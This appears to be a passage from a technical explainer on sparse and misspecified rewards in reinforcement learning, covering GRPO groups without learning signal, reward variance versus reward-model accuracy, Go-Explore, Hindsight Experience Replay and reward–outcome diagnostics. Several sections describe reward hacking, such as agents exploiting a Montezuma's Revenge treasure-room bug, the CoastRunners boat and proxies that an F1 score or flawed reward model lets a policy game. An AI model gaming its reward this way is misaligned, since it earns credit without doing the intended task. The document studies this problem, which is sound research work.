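Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, measured this while training LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model, on 200 Python exercises from the MBPP collection. They used GRPO with groups of four answers and a reward of 1 for a correct program. During training, 83 percent of the answers received no reward and 74 percent of the groups gave no learning signal. Learning stalled for about the first 600 steps, but the model later reached roughly 40 percent accuracy on the training problems under the same reward.

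If every answer had a 17 percent chance of being correct, the formula predicts that only about 48 percent of the groups of four would give no signal. The actual share is higher because success rates vary between problems and over time. For example, if the model solves one problem half the time and another never, its average success rate is 25 percent and 56 percent of its groups of four give no signal. If it solves both problems a quarter of the time, the average is the same but only 32 percent give no signal.

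Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that variation in success rates across problems can never reduce the share of groups without signal. In one run, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with groups of four. Of 800 groups, 54.75 percent were all wrong and 14.5 percent were all correct, so about 69 percent gave no signal. The formula gives only 32 percent if every problem has a success rate of 25 percent, roughly the model's accuracy before training.

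Nie and colleagues also report that 90 percent of pairs matched, but this is probably too high. They put the success rate at 0 on 57.5 percent of problems and at 1 on another 22.5 percent, with an average of 32.5 percent. These numbers fit together only if the rate was about one half on the other problems, which suggests the researchers estimated each rate from two answers. If so, 80 percent of pairs actually matched.

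Many sampled answers are still wasted even with stronger models and larger groups. Zhang and colleagues trained two models on maths with groups of 16 answers per problem. All 16 answers were wrong on about 34 percent of problems for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 24 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model.

A strict pass mark can leave even less to learn from. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a model whose answers had to meet a list of criteria. Under a pass-or-fail reward, only 21 of 6,000 answers received any reward. GRPO compared the answers in groups of six, so at least 97.9 percent of the groups contained only zeros and gave no signal. Some failed answers had scored as high as 0.92 out of 1 on the criteria but got the same zero as the worst ones. Under a graded reward based on the same kind of criteria,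 62.2 percent of answers received a nonzero reward.

In other cases, no one has counted the groups. *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to write programs for graphics processors, applied the formula to a success rate of 6 percent and groups of eight. By this estimate, about 61 percent of groups contain no success. The true share could well be higher, given how uneven success rates were in the measured runs.

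### A repair that uses the failed groups

Nie and colleagues propose a simple fix they call the Sign advantage. It gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. When a whole group is wrong, the algorithm makes all of those answers less likely, whereas GRPO would do nothing.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps with groups of four, using seven random seeds for each method. The model initially solved 25.5 percent of the test problems. Training with a variant of GRPO raised this to 28.4 percent, and training with the Sign advantage raised it to 73.8 percent. In a run they logged in detail, the share of all-wrong groups fell from 70 to 10 percent with the Sign advantage, while about 70 percent of the groups still gave the GRPO variant no learning signal.

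Groups of eight removed most of this gap, with the GRPO variant reaching 81.7 percent and the Sign advantage 85.8 percent. This supports the diagnosis, since larger groups should help if identical rewards are the problem, but it also means the Sign advantage matters mainly for small groups. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, models trained with groups of eight scored slightly lower with the Sign advantage than with the GRPO variant (29.3 against 32.3 percent), and results varied widely between seeds.

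The 45-point gain may also reflect less improvement in maths than it seems to. In a separate test on 200 of the problems, with randomly sampled answers of up to 512 tokens, the untrained model got 81.4 percent right on average. It could apparently solve most of the problems already, so much of what it learned may have been to give its answer in the required form or within the length limit.

The Sign advantage gave no improvement for the weakest model, Qwen3.5-2B, which stayed at 17.4 percent. The gradient formula helps to explain this. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples, so subtracting a fixed number from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The Sign advantage is $2r - 1$, so its expected update is $2\nabla_\theta\, p$, which still vanishes as $p$ goes to 0. Penalizing a failure makes that wrong answer less likely, but if the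 right answer has a probability of 0.0001, nearly all of the freed probability goes to other wrong answers.

Another approach, used by Zhang and colleagues, is to allow extra attempts at problems where the first eight all failed, stopping as soon as one is correct. Together with two other changes, this reduced the share of all-wrong problems from 34 to 26 percent for their smaller model and from 24 to 18 percent for the larger one. It also roughly halved the computation, but test accuracy barely changed (34.5 against 34.0 percent for the smaller model).

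### A perfect ranking with almost no signal

Rewards with more than two values can fail in the same way. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Its predictions serve as the proxy reward. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks in the same order as the true reward.

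Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. Razin and colleagues show that the speed of learning also depends on the gaps between them, which they measure by the reward variance. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, this is

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers drawn independently from the policy. It is large if the reward clearly separates the answers that the model is likely to give. For a success-or-nothing reward, it equals $p(1-p)$, the same factor as in the gradient.

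Suppose a model in training can give a poor, decent or excellent answer to a question. The true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, but the reward model gives 0, 0.01 and 1. Its accuracy is perfect because it ranks the answers correctly. If the model in training gives the poor and decent answers about half the time each and the excellent one only once in a million, the variance is 0.0625 under the true reward but about 0.000026 under the reward model. The reward model's only large gap is between the excellent answer and the other two, and the excellent answer hardly ever comes up, so the gradient is small.

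This reward model is also hackable despite its perfect accuracy, because it can misrank policies that choose at random, as with the cleaning robots. A policy that always gives the decent answer has an expected true reward of 0.5. A policy that gives the excellent answer a quarter of the time and the poor one otherwise has an expected true reward of 0.25. The reward model gives the first policy 0.01 and the second 0.25, so it ranks the worse policy higher.

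Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on training time. Let $t$ be the time until the expected reward on some prompt has risen by a chosen amount. Then

$$t \geq C \times \left(\text{average reward variance at the start}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where the average is over the training prompts. $C$ depends on the size of the rise, the maximum length of an answer and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, among other things. The bound applies whether we measure progress by the proxy reward or by the true one.

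Earlier work had shown that a low variance means a small gradient. The proof also establishes that the higher derivatives, which govern how fast the gradient can change, are small, so the gradient stays small in the region around the policy.

The bound gives only a minimum time, and the actual time can be far longer. When the success rate falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, the variance term in the bound grows about tenfold, but the time in the two-action example grew about 750-fold. The proof also assumes gradient flow with exact gradients. In theory, a network whose outputs became much more sensitive during training could escape sooner.

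Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward. For any true ranking of the answers, we can keep the order but give nearly equal rewards to all the answers that the model is likely to produce. The accuracy stays at 100 percent, but we can make the reward variance as small as we like and the lower bound on training time as large as we like.

An almost completely inaccurate reward can improve a model much faster than a correct one. Razin and colleagues construct a reward that scores a single good answer highly and ranks the remaining answers in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2 percent of answer pairs correctly. Training on it still raises the true reward by a chosen amount within a time proportional to $1/\pi(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the initial probability of the good answer. They prove this for a simplified policy in which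 each answer has its own adjustable number. So even this reward needs a model that already gives the good answer reasonably often.

The same reward model can also work well for training one language model and poorly for another, because the variance of its rewards, like their sparsity, depends on which answers the language model is likely to give. In best-of-N, the reward model only picks the best of several finished answers and there is no training, so correct ranking is enough and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

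Multiplying all the rewards by a large number increases the variance but does not solve the problem. When the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a few samples may be mostly noise, and larger rewards magnify that noise too. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling up the rewards did not change their results. Liu and colleagues had a related problem with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so can magnify very small differences in reward. Their training became unstable and collapsed, and removing the division fixed this.

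### Testing the theory on Pythia

Razin and colleagues tested these predictions by training the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used an existing high-quality reward model as the true reward instead of collecting human preferences. They then trained five new reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from Pythia's own answers. A sixth reward model ranked answers exactly as the true reward did, but with smaller gaps between their scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale to make their variances comparable. They also trained Pythia directly on the true reward.

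| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from Pythia | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from Pythia | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from Pythia | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from Pythia | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None from Pythia | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
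| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward never put two answers in the wrong order, but training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, Pythia's true reward rose faster when it trained on one of the imperfect reward models than when it trained on the true reward itself.

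After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on Pythia's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in true reward. This negative correlation does not establish a general rule, because there were only seven rewards and the researchers had built one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy best predicted the gain in true reward, with a correlation of 0.94.

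The advantage of the imperfect reward models was temporary. Razin and colleagues warn that if training on them continues for long enough, the true reward levels off sooner and may then fall because of reward hacking. Fast early improvement is therefore not evidence that a reward is right. Training worked poorly with reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but not on Pythia's own, and it tended to cause reward hacking.

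A second experiment used several language models and four publicly available reward models. One reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own reward. But it was inaccurate, and those gains did not carry over into a higher true reward. Higher variance lets an agent increase the reward it is trained on faster, but this is useful only if that reward is accurate.

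A reward can also vary enough at the start of training but provide too little signal later in the run. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a case in which the true reward has higher initial variance than a flawed proxy, but the policy learns more slowly from it. The true reward gives a mediocre answer a fair amount, so the policy soon gives that answer almost every time. The variance then collapses, and progress towards the best answer stalls. The proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low reward, which leads the policy directly to the best one. In the three-answer example, the reward of 0.01 for a decent answer could help in the same way if the excellent answer were common enough to learn from directly.

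## Can agents fail under a reward that later proves adequate?

The most direct way to show that a reward did not cause a failure is to train a successful agent on the same reward. Suppose agents trained on some reward fail for years, and then someone changes how they explore, what data they learn from or which policy they start with. If the success rate rises while the reward stays the same, the reward could have guided the earlier agents to the goal, and they were missing something else.

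This argument works only if we measure success separately from the reward, and if the training reward stayed the same. The second condition is easy to get wrong, including in the best-known case.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a maze of rooms, collecting keys to open doors and avoiding skulls and laser gates. Even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. Deep Q-networks, which replace the table in Q-learning with a neural network, could not reliably find a way out of the first room, and neither could several of their successors.

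*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that exploration may not have been the whole problem, because an agent pressing buttons at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. So agents occasionally received the reward, but the networks learned little from it, as we would expect when successes are rare and the gradient is tiny.

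Their own method, Random Network Distillation (RND), rewards the agent for seeing unfamiliar screens. It uses two extra neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to predict the first network's output on the screens the agent has visited. Its predictions are poor on unfamiliar screens, so RND uses the prediction error as a novelty bonus. The agent trains on the game's reward plus this bonus, which shrinks as a screen becomes familiar.

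The average score was 8,152 with the bonus, while PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, averaged 2,497 without it. But a different novelty bonus, based on how badly a network predicted what would come next, led to an average of only 400. The agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms because randomness in the controls made it impossible to predict which room it would end up in.

RND changed the training reward but not the game's scoring. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, and they still found more than half the rooms on the first level. RND therefore shows that an agent can reach high scores, but it is weaker evidence that the game score can train an agent to do so.

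Go-Explore provides that evidence. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, separated finding a route from learning to follow it:

1. The program shrinks each screen to a crude 11×8 greyscale image and treats screens that then look the same as one place. It keeps an archive of places, with the best route found to each.
2. It picks a place from the archive, restores the saved state of the game there, and takes up to 100 random actions.
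3. It adds any new places to the archive, and replaces an old route if the new one has a higher score or is shorter with the same score.
4. Once it has good routes, PPO trains a neural network from a point near the end of a route. When the network scores at least as well as the recorded route from there, its starting point moves back a little, until it can play from the beginning.

The first three steps use no neural network. In the fourth, a network trains on the game score, with random delays and repeated actions added so that it can't just memorise a sequence of button presses.

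| Method | Help with exploration | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-networks and similar algorithms | None | 2,500 or lower |
| PPO | None | 2,497 |
| RND | Novelty bonus | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore | Archive of screens | 43,763 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | Archive of positions, rooms, levels and keys | 666,474 |

For comparison, human experts average 34,900. Some of the algorithms in the first row had trained on up to 22 billion frames of the game.

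Go-Explore could save and restore the game during training and most of the other algorithms could not, so the comparison between them is unfair, but that hardly matters for judging the reward. The results also make it unlikely that the network succeeded by copying the recorded routes, which would be a more serious problem because the reward would then deserve little credit. In the version with game knowledge, the recorded routes scored between 35,200 and 51,900 and ended at level 3, while the trained networks solved an average of 49.7 levels. It helped that the later levels are nearly identical to level 3, but the networks were clearly doing more than replaying a demonstration.

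A robot task gives a cleaner comparison because it rewards only success. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf. Two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. Neither PPO nor an agent with a novelty bonus received any reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves in about a fiftieth as many frames, and the policies trained from those routes succeeded in 99 percent of trials.

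### An adequate reward with a bug in it

Go-Explore also found a bug in Montezuma's Revenge. Each level ends in a treasure room where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. The game normally moves the player on after a while, but a particular sequence of actions lets the player stay indefinitely. Of the 100 exploration runs without game knowledge, 57 solved the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route exploited the bug. The researchers removed these routes before training the networks.

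The score that can guide an agent through the first level can also reward it for never starting the second. This problem can't be observed in an agent that can't get out of the first room. A later success shows that a reward can lead to the goal, but the reward may still have an exploitable flaw, and the better exploration that produced the success may also expose that flaw.

Even without the bug, the score sometimes rewards actions that keep the player from finishing the level. Burda and colleagues explain that the first level has four keys and six doors, and that each key works only once. To finish the level, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors, but opening easier doors gives points immediately. RND agents rarely learned to save the keys.

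The game Pitfall shows that agents can fail for a long time under a reward that later proves adequate. It has only 32 positive rewards, scattered over 255 rooms, and many actions lose points. Ordinary agents learned to stand still or pace near the start. RND found no positive reward either. The 2019 version of Go-Explore also found none when its archive used shrunken screens, although it reached about 22 rooms. When the researchers gave the archive the agent's position and room number instead, the trained networks averaged 59,494 points.

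Until then, no algorithm had scored above zero on Pitfall without using human demonstrations or a deterministic version of the game. These failures would have been just as likely if the score had been useless for training, so repeated failure, even by many algorithms, doesn't show whether a reward is adequate.

### Learning from the wrong target

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses a task so simple that we can calculate how rare the reward is. The agent sees a row of $n$ bits (zeros and ones) and a target row, both chosen at random, and flips one bit on each step. The reward is 0 when the row matches the target and −1 otherwise. An episode lasts $n$ steps.

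It's hard to find fault with this reward, but an agent that hasn't learned to use the target will hardly ever see anything except −1. There are $2^n$ possible rows, and an episode visits at most $n$ of them after the start, so the chance of hitting the target is at most

$$\frac{n}{2^n}.$$

This is about one episode in 630 with 13 bits and one in 22 trillion with 50 bits. A deep Q-network could solve the task only up to 13 bits. A novelty bonus would not help much, because there are far too many rows to visit.

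With Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), the same kind of network solved the task with up to 50 bits. HER treats a failed attempt at one target as a successful attempt at another. Suppose the row starts at 0000, the target is 0011, and the agent flips the second, fourth, first and fourth bits. It ends at 1100, having received a reward of −1 at every step. HER stores this episode unchanged, then stores a second copy in which the target is 1100. In the copy, the agent reaches its target, so the reward is no longer always −1.

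The second copy is legitimate because flipping a bit has the same effect whatever the target is. The network takes the target as an input, so what it learns about rows it has reached can carry over to rows it has never reached. The learning algorithm must also be able to learn from actions chosen for another purpose, as Q-learning can. HER changes the targets in the training data but not the rule for scoring an attempt, and the agent must still reach the original kind of random target when tested.

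*Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) applies the idea to a different family of algorithms, with similar results. Ordinary policy gradients learned an 8-bit version of the task well, but at 16 bits, hindsight made learning stable and efficient. The method needs some tuning, though. *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (Vazaios et al., 2025) combined it with AlphaZero, which plans by searching through possible moves. The agent struggled to learn with too few relabelled examples and became unstable with too many. So even with the right method and a correct reward, one badly chosen setting can make a run fail.

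Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested HER on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The reward again depended only on whether the object was at the target. The standard algorithm solved none of the three tasks, and adding a novelty bonus brought some progress only on sliding. With HER, the algorithm solved all three almost perfectly, though lifting also required starting half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper.

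A designer who blamed the reward for the original failures might have replaced it with one based on the distance between the object and the target. The researchers tried several rewards of this kind, and the robot solved none of the tasks with any of them, with or without HER. For these tasks, the distance-based rewards worked worse than the sparse one, although they were meant to make learning easier. In some runs the robot learned not to touch the box at all, probably because a clumsy push in the wrong direction reduced its reward.

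### Problems a language model never solves

A language model that gets every attempt at a problem wrong is in the same position as the bit-flipping agent, but researchers usually can't relabel its mistakes, because a wrong answer to one maths problem is seldom the right answer to another useful one. They can instead change which problems the model practises on, or give it some help at the start.

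Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did both with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find the ones a model rarely or never solved. A stronger teacher model wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these hard problems, and the model was trained to imitate them. The researchers then trained the model using ordinary GRPO with the usual right-or-wrong reward, on problems chosen to suit its current ability. They repeated this cycle three times.

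They tested the models on 560 competition problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Their main measure was pass@256, the share of problems for which at least one of 256 answers is correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points compared with the original models, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a model failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of them.

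Some of these gains could be luck. A model with a 0.5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 28 percent of the time, so it may solve the problem in the next batch without having learned anything. But luck alone should have produced about as many losses as gains. A total of 350 cases were unsolved after training, which means that only 38 went from solved to unsolved.

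What the models learned is less clear. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, initially solved only 16.7 percent of AIME 2024 problems even with 256 attempts, which is surprisingly poor for a model built for reasoning. Another, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, initially solved 141 of 1,948 training problems on the first try in every test. After 25 worked solutions and a round of reinforcement learning on only the problems it had never solved, this rose to 1,070. Such a broad gain after so little teaching suggests that part of it came from something general, such as finishing in time or giving the answer in the expected form.

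This doesn't matter much to whether the reward was adequate. Either way, the models improved under a right-or-wrong reward that ordinary training had used less effectively. The larger gap is that Cai and colleagues do not report how the models did after imitation alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the reward. Go-Explore is stronger evidence here because its networks far outscored the routes they learned from.

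Hints can also make a problem more likely to be solved. Cai and colleagues mention earlier work on reverse curricula, in which a model starts from a late stage of the reasoning and only has to finish it, much as a Go-Explore network can be trained from near the end of a route. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 40 percent of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is about 0.0001, and only 0.17 percent of groups of 16 answers would contain a success. If we supply the first seven steps, the chance rises to 0.064 and about 65 percent of groups would contain one. The verifier checks the same final answer in both cases. The designer then has to shorten the hint gradually so that the model learns to solve the whole problem, not just to finish solutions it is given.

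### When the reward changes too

In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) repaired a run by changing its reward. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions about long conversations, using notes retrieved from earlier sessions. At first, the task reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. They used GRPO with groups of four answers, the most that would fit on their single GPU. The task reward stayed at zero for several hundred training steps. The model could still earn a small bonus for formatting, but it got no signal about whether its answers were right.

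The researchers then switched to an F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{words shared with the reference}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the reference}}.$$

By the fifth step, the average task reward was 0.23, and it varied enough between answers to learn from.

This confirms that the exact-match run lacked signal, but it is much weaker evidence about whether exact match was a good reward. Changing the reward can help when the original was correct but sparse, as in the bit-flipping task, where rewarding the agent for having fewer wrong bits also works. It can equally help when the original was wrong, as when a designer restores the penalty for the pit in Jueng's grid. An improvement after the change therefore doesn't show whether the original reward was wrong or only sparse.

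The new reward also has faults. One test question asks how many days passed between two events, and the reference answer is "24 days". The wrong answer "33 days" shares one word with the reference and gets an F1 score of 0.5. The correct answer "It took 24 days from your first watering to your first harvest" gets only 0.29 because it is longer. A model could therefore raise its reward by giving shorter answers, whether or not they were right.

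The models had a signal to learn from, but they improved only slightly at the task. The best trained model raised the average F1 score from 0.119 to 0.131 on one benchmark and from 0.141 to 0.155 on the other. A separate AI judge rated the answers from 1 to 5 and gave the trained and untrained models almost the same scores.

Memory-R1, the earlier system that He and colleagues built on, provides better evidence about exact match. It trained its answering model with an exact-match reward and, by their account, achieved strong results with only 152 training examples. It used groups of about 128 answers and updated the whole model, whereas He and colleagues used groups of four and trained only a small set of added weights. Because both changed at once, we can't say which made the difference, but neither involved changing the reward.

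## What does the correlation between reward and outcome show, and when does it mislead?

Training a successful agent on the same reward is strong evidence that the reward was adequate, but it can take years. After a failed run, a designer can first check whether the episodes with higher returns were also more likely to succeed, which is quicker.

The reward–outcome correlation puts a number on this. For every episode in some set, we record the return $G$ and the outcome $S$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Because $S$ has only two values, it simplifies to

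$$\rho = \frac{\bar{G}_{\text{success}} - \bar{G}_{\text{failure}}}{\sigma_G} \times \sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $\bar{G}_{\text{success}}$ and $\bar{G}_{\text{failure}}$ are the average returns of successes and failures, $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation of the return over all the episodes, and $p$ is the success rate.

The correlation between reward and outcome, read together with the size of the return, can suggest why an agent is failing. A positive correlation with low returns suggests missing signal, because successful episodes get more reward but the agent seldom succeeds. A weak or negative correlation with high returns suggests exploitation, because the agent gets its reward from something other than success. Either reading can be wrong, often because of which episodes went into the calculation.

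### Which episodes?

The episodes could all come from one policy, from a series of checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training), or from a mixed set that includes demonstrations of the task. This choice can affect the correlation more than the reward does. In Jueng's grid with a pit reward of 20, walking to the goal, which is the only success, has a return of 6.38, while pacing has −2.00 and going to the pit has 16.86.

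| Episodes in the set | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Trained agent only, always in the pit | undefined |
| Half demonstrations of the route, half pacing | 1 |
| Half demonstrations of the route, half in the pit | −1 |
| One third of each behaviour | −0.06 |

The reward is badly wrong in every row, but it looks perfect in the second because no agent in that set went near the pit.

With checkpoints, we would compare the average return with the success rate at each one. Suppose the average return rises from 1 to 5 over five checkpoints, while the success rates are 10, 20, 30, 20 and 0 percent. The correlation is 1 over the first three checkpoints, −0.98 over the last three and −0.28 over all five. Pan and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in the Atari game Riverraid, using a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying. The true reward rose with the proxy early in training, but further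 training on the proxy lowered the true reward.

### Three runs of 1,000 episodes

Even with a single policy and plenty of episodes, the coefficient can be hard to interpret if successes are rare. Here are three invented runs:

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 5, all with return 1 | 5, all with return 0 | none |
| Failures | 995, all with return 0 | 400 with return 1, 595 with return 0 | 1,000, with any returns |
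| Correlation | 1 | −0.06 | undefined |

Run A is a clear case of a sparse reward. Only the successes earned any reward, so reward and outcome correlate perfectly. The agent's problem is that it succeeds only once in 200 attempts.

Run B looks like reward hacking. There were 400 episodes with a high return and every one of them failed, while the five successes earned nothing. We might expect a strongly negative correlation, but the failures' average return is $400/995 = 0.40$, the standard deviation of the return is 0.49, and

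$$\rho = \frac{0 - 0.40}{0.49} \times \sqrt{0.005 \times 0.995} = -0.06.$$

The square root is only 0.07 because successes are rare. If half the episodes had succeeded, with the returns for successes and for failures unchanged, the correlation would have been −0.50. The correlation therefore depends on how common success is as well as on the difference in return between successes and failures.

In run C, $S$ never varies, so the formula divides zero by zero and the correlation is undefined. This happens whether the agent got no reward or got a high reward through a loophole. If the CoastRunners boat never finished a race, the correlation is undefined for its episodes too, although it is one of the best-known examples of reward hacking. Code that replaces an undefined correlation with 0 would make a purely sparse reward look suspicious.

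Rare successes don't shrink the correlation in run A because high returns are exactly as rare as successes. They do shrink it once the return also varies for other reasons. Suppose run A took place in DoorKey and the designer rescored the same episodes with the denser reward, ignoring the small amounts for movement. Each success now has a return of 1.6. If 400 of the failures got through the door, they have 0.6 each, and the other 595 have 0. The correlation drops from 1 to 0.31. Anyone who took a weak correlation as a sign of exploitation would trust this reward less than the sparse one, even though both rank every success above every failure.

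A simple alternative is to compare the average return of successes with that of failures. These averages are 1 and 0 in run A, 0 and 0.40 in run B, and 1.6 and 0.24 under the denser DoorKey reward. The difference doesn't shrink when successes are rare, although an average over five episodes is not very reliable. In run B, even if success were unrelated to return, there would be about an 8 percent chance that none of the five successes was among the 400 high-return episodes.

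The 400 failures in run B are better evidence. If a real success should earn about 1, then the agent has found a way to earn as much without succeeding, and has used it 400 times. We can make this comparison even in run C, which has no successes.

### Comparing whole rankings

Recording only success or failure treats a parked car and a crashed one as the same. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, instead have a person rank several trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in an episode. They then compare this ranking with the one that the reward gives. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a standard statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

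$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that are tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for full disagreement. You can calculate it without writing down the true reward or training an agent.

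The researchers illustrate this with a self-driving car. Driving safely has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and crashing has −50. A fourth option is to drive safely 90 percent of the time and crash otherwise, for an average return of 4. The reward ranks this 10 percent chance of crashing above staying parked, while most people would prefer the car to stay parked. The reward's ranking matches people's preferences on the other five of the six pairs of options, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

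In Jueng's grid, the designer prefers the goal to pacing and pacing to the pit. The coefficient is 1 with the original pit reward of −10. It drops to 0.82 at −2, where pacing and the pit are tied, then to 0.33 at 5 and −0.33 at 20. The coefficient therefore falls as soon as the reward's ranking differs from the designer's.

Ties make the coefficient less useful for telling a wrong reward from a sparse one. Suppose a person ranks 12 trajectories from best to worst, and the top two are successes. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure puts 20 of the 66 pairs in the right order and ties the other 46, so the coefficient is

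$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{66 \times 20}} = 0.55.$$

A dense reward that never ties but puts 15 of the 66 pairs in the wrong order also has a coefficient of 0.55. This reward misorders some pairs, whereas the sparse reward gives no guidance among failures. A designer can tell the two apart by looking at $Q$ and $X_0$ as well as the coefficient. If the person had ranked the trajectories only as successes or failures, the sparse reward would have had a coefficient of 1.

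Like accuracy, the coefficient depends only on the order of the returns, so a reward can score 1 and still have too little variance to learn from. The advantage is that multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping, whose added terms cancel out along the way and leave an amount that depends only on the starting state. Muslimani and colleagues prove this for endless episodes, provided that the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

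Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tested the coefficient on a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, where an agent tries to stay fed but can't eat while it is thirsty. They repeatedly chose between two reward functions after seeing an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They chose the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time without the coefficient, 93 percent with it, and 95 percent when they also saw a plot of the rankings. Their average workload rating, on a scale of 1 to 7, was 3.19 without the coefficient, 1.96 with it, and 1.83 with both the coefficient and the plot. They were also faster with the coefficient, but the differences were not statistically significant.

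These results probably overstate how useful the coefficient is. The researchers took the "expert" ranking from the same performance measure they used to decide which reward was better, so it contained no human mistakes. They also didn't count the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), gave 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each. All participants could see the returns their weights gave to the trajectories in each pair, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent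 for the other five. The six also reported a 30 percent lower workload.

With so few people, the size of that gap is very uncertain (the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points). Tuning was still slow, and participants changed their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. The researchers therefore developed a smooth version of the coefficient, Soft-TAC, that a program can use to learn a reward from people's preferences. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, Soft-TAC matched or beat the usual training method.

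Both user studies are about choosing a reward before training, and neither tested whether the coefficient can be used to explain why a run failed. Using it that way would require the ranked trajectories to include whatever the agent ended up doing. Muslimani and colleagues warn that trajectories from only part of the environment can miss a fault elsewhere, and recommend collecting clearly different behaviours, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients based on 12 such trajectories closely tracked those based on 1,200, but that environment is a 4×4 grid, with few states where a fault could go unnoticed.

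### Positive correlation before a collapse

In 2022, Pan and colleagues used their deliberately misspecified rewards to test whether reward hacking happens only when the proxy is a poor match for the true reward in the first place. For each network size, they took one checkpoint from the first 1 percent of training and another from when the proxy reward was highest. They measured the correlation between the proxy and true returns over 30 episodes from each checkpoint.

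In most cases the correlation was strongly positive at both checkpoints, though lower at the later one, and reward hacking happened anyway. Still, very highly correlated pairs of rewards showed no hacking, and the only negatively correlated pair showed the most. But with only 30 episodes, we would expect correlations between about −0.36 and 0.36 even if two rewards were unrelated.

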